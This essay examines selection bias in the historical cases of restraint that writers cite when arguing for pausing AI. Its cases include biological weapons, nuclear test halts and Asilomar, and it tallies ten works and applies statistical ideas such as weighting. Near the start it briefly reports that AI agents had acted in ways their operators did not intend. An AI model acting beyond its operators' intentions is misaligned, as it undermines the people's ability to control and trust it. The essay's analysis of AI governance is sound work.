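# Selection bias in the historical cases of restraint cited for AI

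## Restraint, precedents and signals

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute argued that society had already paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects and could do the same with AI.

The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, listed its precedents in a footnote: human cloning, modification of the human germline (the DNA that parents pass on to their children), gain-of-function research (experiments that make a microbe more dangerous or more contagious) and eugenics. The laboratories did not pause, but this form of argument is still used. Nautilus reported in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that in autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI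 called for slower training of new models after AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend, while the American and Chinese governments refused to slow AI by regulation. That October, *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (Fountain, 2026) cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists worked out safety rules for early genetic engineering, as a case in which competing researchers found a way to pause.

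In these arguments, a precedent is a past case offered as evidence about a new one. It can mislead if the two cases differ too much. For example, nobody expected human cloning to bring the commercial or military gains that many people expect from AI. It can also mislead if the writer picked it because it ended well and left out similar cases that ended badly. Close resemblance does not remove this selection bias, and neither does adding more cases chosen the same way.

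### What counts as restraint

Restraint means a decision by a state, company or profession to hold back from something it could do. A country without a nuclear industry, for example, is not showing restraint when it builds no bomb.

Writers on AI also use "restraint" in related senses. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" to mean our ability to steer AI development and hold it back when safety requires it, which a society could have and never use. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the word more narrowly for a strategy in which the United States decides not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. A country could follow this strategy fully and still train larger models.

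A restraint episode is one announced or visible act of restraint, counted from the day it began, whatever its outcome. Counting from the signing of a treaty instead would leave out every halt that never led to one. An episode is unilateral when the actor holds back without a prior agreement that the other side will do the same.

Restraint takes four main forms:

- Renunciation: the actor gives something up for good and attaches no condition. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme.
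- Moratorium: the actor stops for a time, stated or open, and may start again. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from 31 March 1958.
- Deferral: the actor puts off a step and keeps the option in hand, often to see what the other side will do. In April 1978 President Jimmy Carter put off production of the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation.
- Negotiated limit: the parties agree on a ban or ceiling that binds all of them. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to end all nuclear tests except those underground.

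In practice, one form of restraint can lead to another. The Soviet Union's unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests in 1958 was also a bid for a wider one. When the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower about it, he called on the United States and Britain to renounce further tests, as the State Department's Office of the Historian notes in an *Editorial Note*.

The talks that followed ran into trouble over verification. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on how states might verify limits on AI, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.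 The treaty left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspection. Daley uses this history to show how verification goes wrong, and he warns that an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may lack the parity that some nuclear agreements depended on.

### Three questions for a precedent

A past case can bear on three separate questions: whether the party that announced restraint kept to it, whether a rival responded by holding back as well, and whether a rival believed the restraint was real.

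Different arguments need different evidence. Promises that held are enough to show that a company could keep a promise to pause. Fountain's comparison needs cases in which rivals reciprocated, because he describes the AI race as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, which also cites Asilomar, cautions that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. A government that hopes its own pause will calm a nervous adversary needs the adversary to believe the pause is real.

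Judgments about whether restraint held depend on what outsiders could see. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), the moratorium that Asilomar called for on certain experiments "has been universally observed". Around the time of Asilomar, however, the Soviet state was building a secret weapons programme around recombinant DNA, the gene-splicing technique that had worried the biologists there. The claim of universal observance can therefore cover only laboratories whose work was visible, though the secret programme does not prove that Soviet scientists broke the moratorium, which lasted only months.

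The end of the American biological weapons programme shows that a rival can match a state's restraint in a treaty but not in practice. Nixon's renunciation held, and the United States finished destroying its stocks in the middle of 1971, according to CISSM (2019), a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. CISSM also reports that the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of that year. The expansion was secret, and on 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls the Soviet decision "essentially the opposite" of Nixon's, because it aimed to engineer bacteria and viruses that would make better weapons than natural strains.

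Soviet officials did not take the Americans at their word either. CISSM's summary describes those of ministerial rank whom the United States invited to visit as "dismissive, disdainful". The Soviets also appear to have raised production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were still making one, as Bangor Daily News reported in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), an article about a book Zilinskas co-wrote on the programme's history. False stories spread by American intelligence may have helped mislead them.

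So the American restraint held, the Soviet Union gave a false public answer, and Soviet officials did not believe in the American restraint. The American decision is well documented, but the Soviet files remain secret. Zilinskas had to rely largely on former staff of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the programme, who did not have the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decisions. We therefore know much more about what Soviet leaders did than about why they did it.

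### Signals, cheap and costly

A signal is an act or statement from which others draw conclusions about what the sender intends or is able to do. Cheap talk is a signal that costs the sender almost nothing, whether or not the sender means it. A costly signal conveys intent because an insincere actor would find it too expensive to copy. A tenant's statement to his landlord that he plans to stay for years is cheap talk, but paying for a new kitchen himself is a costly signal, because he would be unlikely to spend the money if he meant to leave in the spring.

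Patell and Guest use the term slightly more broadly, for acts that use cost either to inform others or to change the sender's own incentives, and they distinguish four kinds of cost. For example, when a country mobilises troops in a crisis, the expense shows rivals that it will give up a lot to get its way. Mobilising also makes the country more likely to win if war comes. They call a pledge a credible commitment when adversaries believe that the sender will keep it.

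Restraint is harder to signal than resolve. Troops at a border are evidence of a willingness to fight, but inactivity is weak evidence of good intentions, because an actor with bad intentions may also hold back for a while. Patell and Guest consider a state that expects AI to give it overwhelming power. Such a state could feign restraint until it had that power and then break its word, and the prize might be too large for the usual penalties, such as a damaged reputation, to deter it. Their argument is theoretical and concerns an extreme case. They think much less would be enough to reassure adversaries who doubt that such power is possible, or that the United States would want to use it against them.

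Eisenhower (1958), in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, reasoned similarly about a real halt. He found it "peculiar" that the Soviet Union should stop testing just after a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity", and should add "in small type" that it might test again if the United States went ahead with a series it had already announced. The timing, wording and manner of the declaration, he wrote, raised questions about its real significance. A government that has just finished its tests gives up little by stopping, so an insincere government could have made the same announcement and given up about as little. But Eisenhower was not a neutral judge, since his own test series was about to begin and he had reason to play down a halt that made it look bad.

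A large sacrifice does not guarantee belief either. A state that wanted to keep its biological weapons would give up a great deal by destroying them, yet Soviet officials remained unconvinced after the United States destroyed biological weapons in 1971, perhaps because they could not rule out a second stock elsewhere.

### Labels for what happened next

Five labels describe how a restraint episode turned out. Four of them concern conduct and the fifth concerns belief.

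| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Matched | The other side held back in return. |
| Reversed | A party that had been holding back resumed. |
| Exploited | The other side used the restraint to gain an advantage or to harm the party that held back. |
| Ignored | The other side's conduct did not change. |
| Disbelieved | The other side took the restraint for deception, weakness or propaganda. |

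An episode can fit more than one of these labels over time, and a summary of only its beginning and end may hide one. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues against such a pause, divides moratoriums into those that end quickly and those that later become lasting legal bans. It puts the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research in the first group, and the 1958 nuclear test halt in the second, because the treaty of 1963 followed it. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States did the same within weeks. The treaty was also narrower than the original halt, since Khrushchev had promised to stop all tests and the treaty allowed underground ones. A summary that mentions only 1958 and 1963 makes the episode look like a pause that became law, when in fact the pause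 broke down and a narrower agreement followed.

It can be hard to tell whether a rival exploited restraint or ignored it, because the difference depends on motive. A rival ignores restraint if it builds the weapons it would have built anyway, and exploits it if it builds more because the other side has stopped. The two can look identical from outside, and where the archives are closed, as the Soviet ones are, a historian may be unable to say which happened.

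"Disbelieved" needs its own column because disbelief can accompany any kind of conduct. Eisenhower doubted the Soviet halt in April 1958, yet the United States began a test halt of its own at the end of October. If "disbelieved" were a fifth outcome on the same list, a classifier could record only the doubt or the American halt for that year. The evidence also differs. Tests and stockpiles leave physical traces that other governments can sometimes detect, while evidence of belief comes from letters, minutes and memoirs, whose writers often had reasons to sound more suspicious or more trusting than they were.

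### Selection on the outcome

Selection on the outcome means choosing historical cases because of the result one wants to explain or predict, then treating their record as typical. A list of technologies the world has paused, drawn up to show that the world can pause, is open to this bias because it leaves out failed attempts at restraint. One success proves that restraint is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often restraint works. The bias can also favor pessimists. Weapons that engineers sketched and governments quietly dropped leave few records, while every arms race leaves many, so a historian who starts from the famous races will underestimate how much restraint there was.

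## Which precedents AI governance writers cite

If writers on AI pick precedents because they ended well, they should name mostly successes, say little about how they found them, and leave out similar cases that failed. Ten works that use past cases to argue about slowing AI allow a rough check of this pattern. The short lists in essays and open letters fit it. Two larger collections fit it less well, because their compilers said openly that they were collecting cases of restraint. A separate group of academic and policy surveys, which also look for failures, does not fit it.

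There seems to be no published audit of these citations, so the tally below is new and nobody else has checked it. The ten works are not a random sample. They are prominent or easy to find, all are in English, and several borrow from one another, so the counts may not hold for the rest of the field.

### Biological weapons as a precedent

Six of the ten works name biological weapons. The earliest is *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that people should limit the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and he offered the American renunciation of biological weapons as a "shining example of relinquishment". He reasoned that creating such weapons would take an enormous effort but rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer without them.

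That reasoning holds whatever the Soviet Union did. But Joy also hoped the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons could help the world build a habit of giving up dangerous technologies, which requires other countries to comply too. He does not mention the secret Soviet programme when he makes this point.

Joy was selective about the biological case, where he described only what the United States did. He gave much more space to a failure of restraint, the atomic bomb, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs.

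The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used the same precedent more loosely. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, argued for a hard limit on the computation used to train any AI system. He listed human cloning, human germline engineering, eugenics and "advanced bioweapons" as evidence that people can choose not to build things. The institute's 2023 open letter had listed the first three as well, but with gain-of-function research instead of advanced bioweapons.

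The substitution is awkward because the Soviet programme aimed to develop advanced bioweapons. Aguirre's wording partly allows for this, since he was describing technologies that humanity "has either chosen not to develop, or chosen to cease advancing". Still, a reader who knew only his list would probably conclude that every government had held back.

Only two of the six works mention the Soviet programme where they discuss such cases, and both do so in footnotes. One is *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. It argues that social norms can restrain powerful technologies, but concedes that governments and companies will do things that most people think unethical if they can do them secretly. The footnote gives Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of this that came to the author's mind.

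The other footnote, in Carlsmith's essay on restraining AI, matters more to his argument. He thinks a state could hide research on better algorithms far more easily than it could hide a large data centre. His parallel is the biological weapons ban, which had no effective verification system. The risk of hidden research is one reason he thinks an international pause might last a few years but doubts it could last for decades.

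### How the writers found their cases

Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, has the largest collection of cases. In comments on an online forum, he described a longlist of about 160 candidates and said that many of them needed much more analysis. The project covers restraint chosen by one party, coordinated among several or imposed by outsiders. Maas also rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to advanced AI, and he says these ratings are subjective.

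*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), an essay on the academic law blog Verfassungsblog, presents a sample of cases of restraint. Some are strong. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

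Other cases have little to do with caution. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, and conflicts of interest among French officials ended a hovertrain project.

Maas searched for technologies that people had delayed or abandoned, and he did not claim that his list could show how often restraint fails. His main claim about frequency was that restraint is more common than we think. He also warned that AI lacks some of the features that made past restraint easier, such as a long delay before any profitable use, and that the history is not a blueprint for policy.

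AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is even more explicit about its selection. It collects cases in which an actor could expect to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, out of concern for harm to others. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a promising one and work through a set of questions about it. They want to know when such concerns can outweigh a large incentive.

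Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, completed three studies:

- Geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments.
- Nuclear power, which some countries have banned or made very expensive. Italy banned it, and Germany decided to close its plants in 2011. The estimated loss is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
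- Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Ethics boards rarely approve them. The group estimates that the lack of early trials for COVID-19 cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1,000,000 lives.

Even these successes are partial. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years. Scientists also ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. People still held back from large-scale use in both cases, but saying only that the world resisted leaves out how much the restraint loosened.

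AI Impacts also raises the most damaging doubt about its own studies, which is that it is unclear who would have collected the money. Releasing a vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. If a company gives up something worth a trillion dollars to society but very little to itself, its restraint doesn't show that norms can outweigh a trillion-dollar incentive. Companies expect to capture much more of the value of AI, so the three studies may overstate what norms could do there.

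Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, gave a more informal list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). It covers technologies that she would "guess" had substantial economic value and that people had slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning, early work on recombinant DNA, and much medical research. Her medical example is the American drug regulator's ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She does not say how she chose the entries, and some are tentative. After listing nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, she adds that maybe these "just aren't useful", in which case giving them up required little restraint.

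Later writers drew on these early lists. Aguirre refers readers to Grace's essay in a footnote on the history. *List #1*, a post arguing that stopping advanced AI is hard but possible, quotes both Maas and Grace. Precedents that appear in four places may therefore reflect the choices of one or two people.

Fountain and Homeland Security Newswire chose Asilomar as their precedent, which was already on Grace's list as a moratorium that led to lasting research guidelines. It is a natural choice, since the scientists restrained themselves before any government made them. But citing it again adds no evidence, because it is the same episode.

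### Cases that were never restraint

Some entries in these lists do not fit the definition of restraint. Readers of Maas's essay disputed the electric car example most. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined, which Maas attributed to buyers coming to see petrol cars as more masculine. One reader found that deeply implausible and blamed batteries, which improved about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another replied that the two explanations overlap, because electric cars seemed feminine partly due to their shorter journeys and not needing to be cranked by hand.

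Whichever explanation is right, customers bought a different car, and no state, company or profession decided to hold back. Maas also lists the flying shuttle, which nobody decided to hold back either. It reached weavers only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Both cases can show that technology does not advance automatically, but not that people can refuse a technology they want.

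The objection is weaker against Maas's essay than it sounds, because he distinguished delays from deliberate decisions to abandon a technology. He also admitted that motives are hard to untangle, and that in some cases people gave up a technology because they thought it would not work or would cost too much. The figure of 160 is more of a problem, because it counts leads to investigate but can be mistaken for a count of restraint episodes.

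Grace makes a similar distinction. She mentions penicillin, which nobody seriously tried to turn into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria. She presents this as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people assume, and does not call it restraint.

Some precedents show how much effort countries can make. Carlsmith cites one from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in 2025 for an international ban on building superintelligent AI. They pointed to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The example supports their view that countries can do very hard things when they feel threatened. But the Allies were racing to defeat an enemy, so the example does not help answer any of the three questions about restraint.

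### The tally

The table below sorts the ten works by the cases they name, how their authors found those cases and which questions the cases bear on. The last column shortens the three questions about a precedent to "kept", "answered" (by a rival's own restraint) and "believed".

| Work | Cases | How the authors found them | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | American renunciation of biological weapons; bans on biological and chemical weapons; as failures, the Baruch Plan and the nuclear arms race | Own choice | Kept, answered; believed in passing |
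| Verfassungsblog (Maas's essay) | Abandoned nuclear programmes, radiological and biological weapons, weather control, electric cars and others | Sample from a longlist of about 160 delays and abandonments | Mostly kept; answered for a few weapons |
| Grace | Medical research, nuclear power, fracking, recombinant DNA, human cloning and genetic modification, weapons, geoengineering | Own guesses | Kept; answered where countries converged |
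| AI Impacts | Geoengineering, nuclear power, challenge trials; uninvestigated cases such as weapons and genetic engineering of humans | Brainstorming, asking others, reading | Kept |
| Future of Life Institute | Human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research, eugenics | Short list in a footnote | Kept |
| Aguirre | Human cloning, germline engineering, eugenics, advanced bioweapons | Short list, with a pointer to Grace | Kept |
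| *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* | Pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research; the nuclear test halt of 1958 | Own choice, sorted by whether the pause lasted | Kept, answered |
| Carlsmith | Nuclear inspections, the chemical weapons ban, national bans on dangerous research; as a failure, the biological weapons ban | Illustrations of separate points | Kept, answered |
| Fountain | Asilomar | Single example | Answered |
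| Homeland Security Newswire | Asilomar, with a warning about commercial rivals | Single example | Answered |

Half of the works name an effort at restraint that failed or broke down. Joy describes the Baruch Plan, Maas the failed ban on radiological weapons, and the essay against an indefinite pause describes moratoriums that ended quickly. AI Impacts and Carlsmith mention the Soviet programme in footnotes. The other five list only cases that their authors thought had worked.

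The pause essay shows that sceptics choose cases too. It is the only one of the ten that opposes a long pause and the only one that organises its examples around how long restraint lasted.

The clearest gap is in the last column. Eight of the ten works offer evidence on whether somebody kept to a decision, but hardly any offer evidence on belief. Joy comes closest by mentioning Soviet distrust as an obstacle to early plans for international control of nuclear energy.

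### Surveys that look for failures

Other work on AI governance includes failures in the evidence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, studied agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. They recorded each agreement's purpose and powers, how its members governed it, and instances of non-compliance. Recording non-compliance for every agreement makes it hard to leave out violations. CNAS (2022), an American security think tank, likewise discussed the successful ban on blinding lasers alongside failed limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities.

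The closest thing to an audit of the precedents cited is a review of one branch of the literature. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, and found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of the lessons concern things that went wrong.

AI governance writers repeatedly cite the Baruch Plan. According to Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe blame its failure on Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The United States had offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under certain conditions, but Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This is direct evidence about a rival's beliefs, which the shorter lists lack.

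Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret from Germany. In 2022 Grace cited his scheme for delaying publication as a model that AI researchers could adapt. Hatz reports that Grace's 2015 study had found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. So the same writer could examine a case critically in a full study and mention it more favourably in a list of options, where there was less room for qualifications.

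These surveys weaken any claim that the whole field ignores failed attempts at restraint, but they do not show that the short lists of precedents are free of selection bias. Hatz left out works that invoke the nuclear analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, so her survey would exclude an open letter that lists four precedents in a footnote. She also mapped what researchers use the analogy for and did not count how each historical case turned out.

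### Cases without a rival

The most popular precedents divide sharply according to whether anyone had to judge the other side's sincerity.

| Case | Works that name it, out of ten | Did a rival have to judge sincerity? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 6 | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons and tests | 6 | Often |
| Recombinant DNA | 4 | No |
| Genetic modification of humans | 4 | No |
| Human cloning | 3 | No |
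| Gain-of-function research | 3 | No |
| Nuclear power | 2 | No |
| Geoengineering | 2 | No |
| Eugenics | 2 | No |

When Italy gave up nuclear power, France kept using its own reactors and did not need to know whether the Italians were sincere. A country that bans human cloning does not become vulnerable to attack by a neighbour that permits it. Both are real cases of restraint and evidence that it can last, but they provide very little evidence of what a government would do if it suspected that a competitor was only pretending to pause.

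A reader of Maas's essay pointed out that many of its examples concern setbacks in one or two countries. Few people doubt that policy can slow AI in one country, the reader argued, but it is less clear whether that slows the technology worldwide or only handicaps the country that held back.

Grace argues that cloning and genetically modifying humans would make countries more competitive, yet countries with very different cultures barely pursue either, without ever having made an explicit agreement. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. She concludes that caution spreads between countries more easily than people who think in terms of arms races expect. Her argument depends on whether governments saw a large advantage in these technologies, because otherwise their restraint is not surprising.

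Her own analysis of AI races shows why belief matters. In one of her models, two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI, and a player who builds loses one unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other.

If neither player builds, each has an expected payoff of 0. If both build, each gets −6. If only one builds, the builder gets −1 and the other gets −10. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

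The same numbers imply a threshold that Grace does not calculate. Let *p* be the chance that the rival builds. Holding back is worth −10*p* on average, and building is worth −6*p* − (1 − *p*), or −1 − 5*p*. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is below one in five. Grace made up the numbers to illustrate the structure, so the exact threshold means little. But a player needs to be fairly confident that the other side is holding back before doing the same, and a list of technologies that had no rival gives no reason for that confidence.

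Carlsmith reaches a similar structure with different numbers, and argues that mutual restraint becomes more likely as each side signals more credibly that it will do its part. He also discusses a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which the United States and China would jointly halt further progress. To support that treaty with history, a writer would need cases in which hostile governments had to decide whether to trust each other.

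The cases without a rival would be better precedents if AI were so dangerous that nobody could gain by building it. A government could then hold back for its own sake, whatever it believed about its competitors. Grace compares this to not eating sand, which people everywhere manage without a treaty or trust because they know what sand does to you. However, all the governments involved would need to agree about the danger. Carlsmith points out that an actor who does not believe in the risk may rush ahead regardless of what anyone else does.

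## What choosing cases by their outcome does to a conclusion

Five of the ten works that cite past restraint as a model for AI name only cases that their authors thought had worked. Social scientists call choosing cases by their outcome "selecting on the dependent variable". The political scientist Barbara Geddes complained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that graduate students learn not to do it, but few remember why.

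A researcher who studies only fast-growing countries can find out what they have in common, but also needs to know whether slow-growing countries lack those features.

### How a sample can create or hide a cause

Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth in poorer countries often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over trade unions and strikes during the years of fastest growth, and several scholars concluded that controlling workers helps an economy grow.

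Geddes tested this on a wider set of countries. She scored each one from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where the government banned or fully controlled unions, or where workers faced severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7% among developing countries in general. Governments repressed workers just as often in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones.

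The same mistake is easy to make with restraint. Szilárd, like the scientists at Asilomar, was worried and acted early, but he had limited success at best. Someone who studied only Asilomar might conclude that restraint follows when worried scientists act early.

In *Designing Social Inquiry*, a textbook on research methods, King, Keohane and Verba (1994) made a stronger claim than Geddes. They wrote that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it, unless the researcher also considers cases with a different outcome. They also described a milder form of the problem, in which the outcome varies but the researcher sees only cases at the top of the range.

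Their example is a business student who wants to know whether accounting courses raise starting salaries. Among all graduates, each extra course is associated with about $10,000 more in salary. But the student looks only at graduates who earned at least $100,000 and finds an increase of about $5,000 per course. This estimate is too low because graduates who took few accounting courses and still earned $100,000 probably had some other advantage, and the student's sample includes many of them.

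For the same reason, inspections could look less useful than they are. Restraint that lasted without inspectors may have lasted because the technology was worth little to those who gave it up. A writer who collects only cases of lasting restraint will include many like this and may conclude that inspectors hardly matter.

Choosing cases by outcome can make a false cause look real or a real cause look weak. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, thought that Geddes had mixed up these two problems. Selection bias in the statistician's sense should have weakened the link between repression and growth among the fast-growing countries, as it weakened the link between courses and salaries among the well-paid graduates, but she found the opposite. They suspected that the countries she added differed in other ways, and they questioned some of her choices. For example, she counted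 Chile and Argentina as countries where repression went with slow growth, while they thought that labour unrest before the repression had helped cause the economic crises. They expected much of the original link to return if such choices were changed.

This dispute matters for anyone who wants to add failures to a list of precedents. Adding cases helps only if restraint works in roughly the same way in all of them, so the writer needs to state a rule for which cases belong. Collier and Mahoney still considered wider comparisons indispensable. They objected that Geddes had applied one theory about the causes of revolutions to Latin American countries that its author had expressly excluded.

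### How a 30% rate becomes 56%

A list of precedents can also mislead about how often something happens. Suppose there have been 40 episodes of restraint and the other side matched 12 of them, so the true rate is 30%.

Suppose a writer has heard of 75% of the matched episodes but only 25% of the others, perhaps because matched restraint often ends in a treaty that historians write about. The writer then knows of 9 matched episodes and 7 others, so 56% of the known episodes are matched. That is almost twice the true rate, though the writer left out no case on purpose.

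Statisticians can correct a sample like this by inverse-probability weighting. They weight each case by one divided by its chance of entering the sample, so cases that are hard to notice count for more.

| | Matched | Not matched | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| Chance that the writer hears of one | 75% | 25% | |
| Episodes the writer knows | 9 | 7 | 56% |
| Weight for each known episode | 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 | 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 | |
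| Weighted total | 12 | 28 | 30% |

Each unmatched episode the writer knows represents four episodes, because the writer missed three for every one found. Each matched episode represents one and a third, because the writer missed only one for every three found.

The arithmetic works because the example gives the chances that an episode is noticed, which someone writing about real cases doesn't know. To know that you have heard of a quarter of the unmatched episodes, you need to know that there were 28, and in that case you don't need the correction.

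The corrected rate depends heavily on an unknown number, *r*, the chance of hearing about a matched episode divided by the chance of hearing about an unmatched one. With 9 matched and 7 unmatched episodes known, the corrected rate is 9 ÷ (9 + 7*r*).

| How much likelier the writer is to hear of a matched episode (*r*) | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 72% |
| Equally likely | 56% |
| Twice as likely | 39% |
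| Three times as likely | 30% |
| Ten times as likely | 11% |

The same 16 cases could therefore come from a world where rivals usually match restraint or from one where they rarely do. Collecting more cases in the same way does not help. If there had been 400 episodes, the writer would know of about 90 matched and 70 unmatched ones, and would still infer a match rate of 56%.

In real cases, unmatched episodes are not equally likely to become known. A broken moratorium between two superpowers is better known than a small country's ignored appeal. When the numbers are small, chance also affects the estimate. If the writer happened to know of 5 unmatched episodes instead of 7, the correct weights would give 38%, and with 9 they would give 25%.

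Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of being included. A writer who listed only successes would have 9 matched episodes, and any weighting of them would give a success rate of 100%. Anyone who estimates a success rate from the four technologies in the Future of Life Institute's footnote has the same problem.

Researchers can still sometimes work out the direction of the bias. King and colleagues imagine a study of how closely American presidents took part in foreign policy decisions. The study uses only decisions with good records, but the most secret meetings, which presidents probably attended most often, leave the fewest records. They suggest listing every crisis in which the president acted publicly, with or without records of the discussions, and checking which kinds of crisis are missing from the study. That gives a rough idea of what the study left out, though the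 list would still miss covert operations.

### What a list of successes can prove

The American decision to give up biological weapons disproves the claim that no government will ever give up a weapon it knows how to make. How the writer found the case does not matter, provided that the restraint was real.

Successes can also show that a supposed necessary condition is not necessary, because a feature missing from even one success cannot be required for success. This logic comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which compares cases with the same outcome. Collier and Mahoney relied partly on it to defend studies of a single outcome against the claim that nothing about causes can be learned from them.

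Successes are the right cases for testing a claim that restraint requires a particular condition. Suppose someone claims that rival powers will give up a weapon only under a treaty. Neither a failed treaty nor an arms race without a treaty can refute that claim. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons without a treaty, which refutes it. The American renunciation of biological weapons likewise shows that a state can keep its word without foreign inspectors.

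A counterexample depends on good evidence that restraint took place. If one of the three powers had secretly kept a stock of radiological weapons, the case would no longer show that rivals can all hold back without a treaty. A writer who uses a few successes as counterexamples therefore has to check each one closely, but does not have to find every failure.

Lists of successes are also a good source of ideas. Geddes thought such studies were ideal for working out in detail how something came about and for suggesting causes that others could test.

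Successful cases can suggest what causes restraint, but testing that idea requires other cases. Collier and Mahoney concluded that researchers cannot overcome selection bias by examining the events within each case more closely. Reading every letter from Asilomar might explain how the biologists reached agreement, but it would not show how often similar meetings end without one.

Researchers who study unusual cases closely tend to find a special combination of causes in each, and may then assume that the same combination matters everywhere. Collier and Mahoney thought the economist Michael Porter might have done this when he studied ten nations that competed well in world markets, or were learning to, and concluded that each nation's problems were unique.

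Sceptics of precedents can make this mistake too. They can nearly always find special circumstances behind a striking success, so finding them does not show that restraint in general depends on such circumstances.

### Unbuilt weapons and hidden ones

The writer in the example overestimated how often rivals match restraint. Maas argues that people usually make the opposite mistake and are too pessimistic about restraint. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, he points out that people remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms control but tend to forget weapons that were proposed but never built. He adds that his list may undercount cases of restraint, because it includes only those that left public records.

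He also thinks people misread the cases they do know about. When a state drops a powerful weapon because of its risk or cost, later observers often assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it, so they don't count the decision as restraint.

Other fields have the same problem with missing evidence. King and colleagues give the example of early African art. Some cultures carved in stone and others in wood, which decays, so some European scholars underestimated the quality of African sculpture. They also cite research on deterrence, the use of threats to stop an opponent from acting. Scholars often studied serious crises, which happen only after deterrence has failed at an earlier stage, so they could miss cases where a threat worked early.

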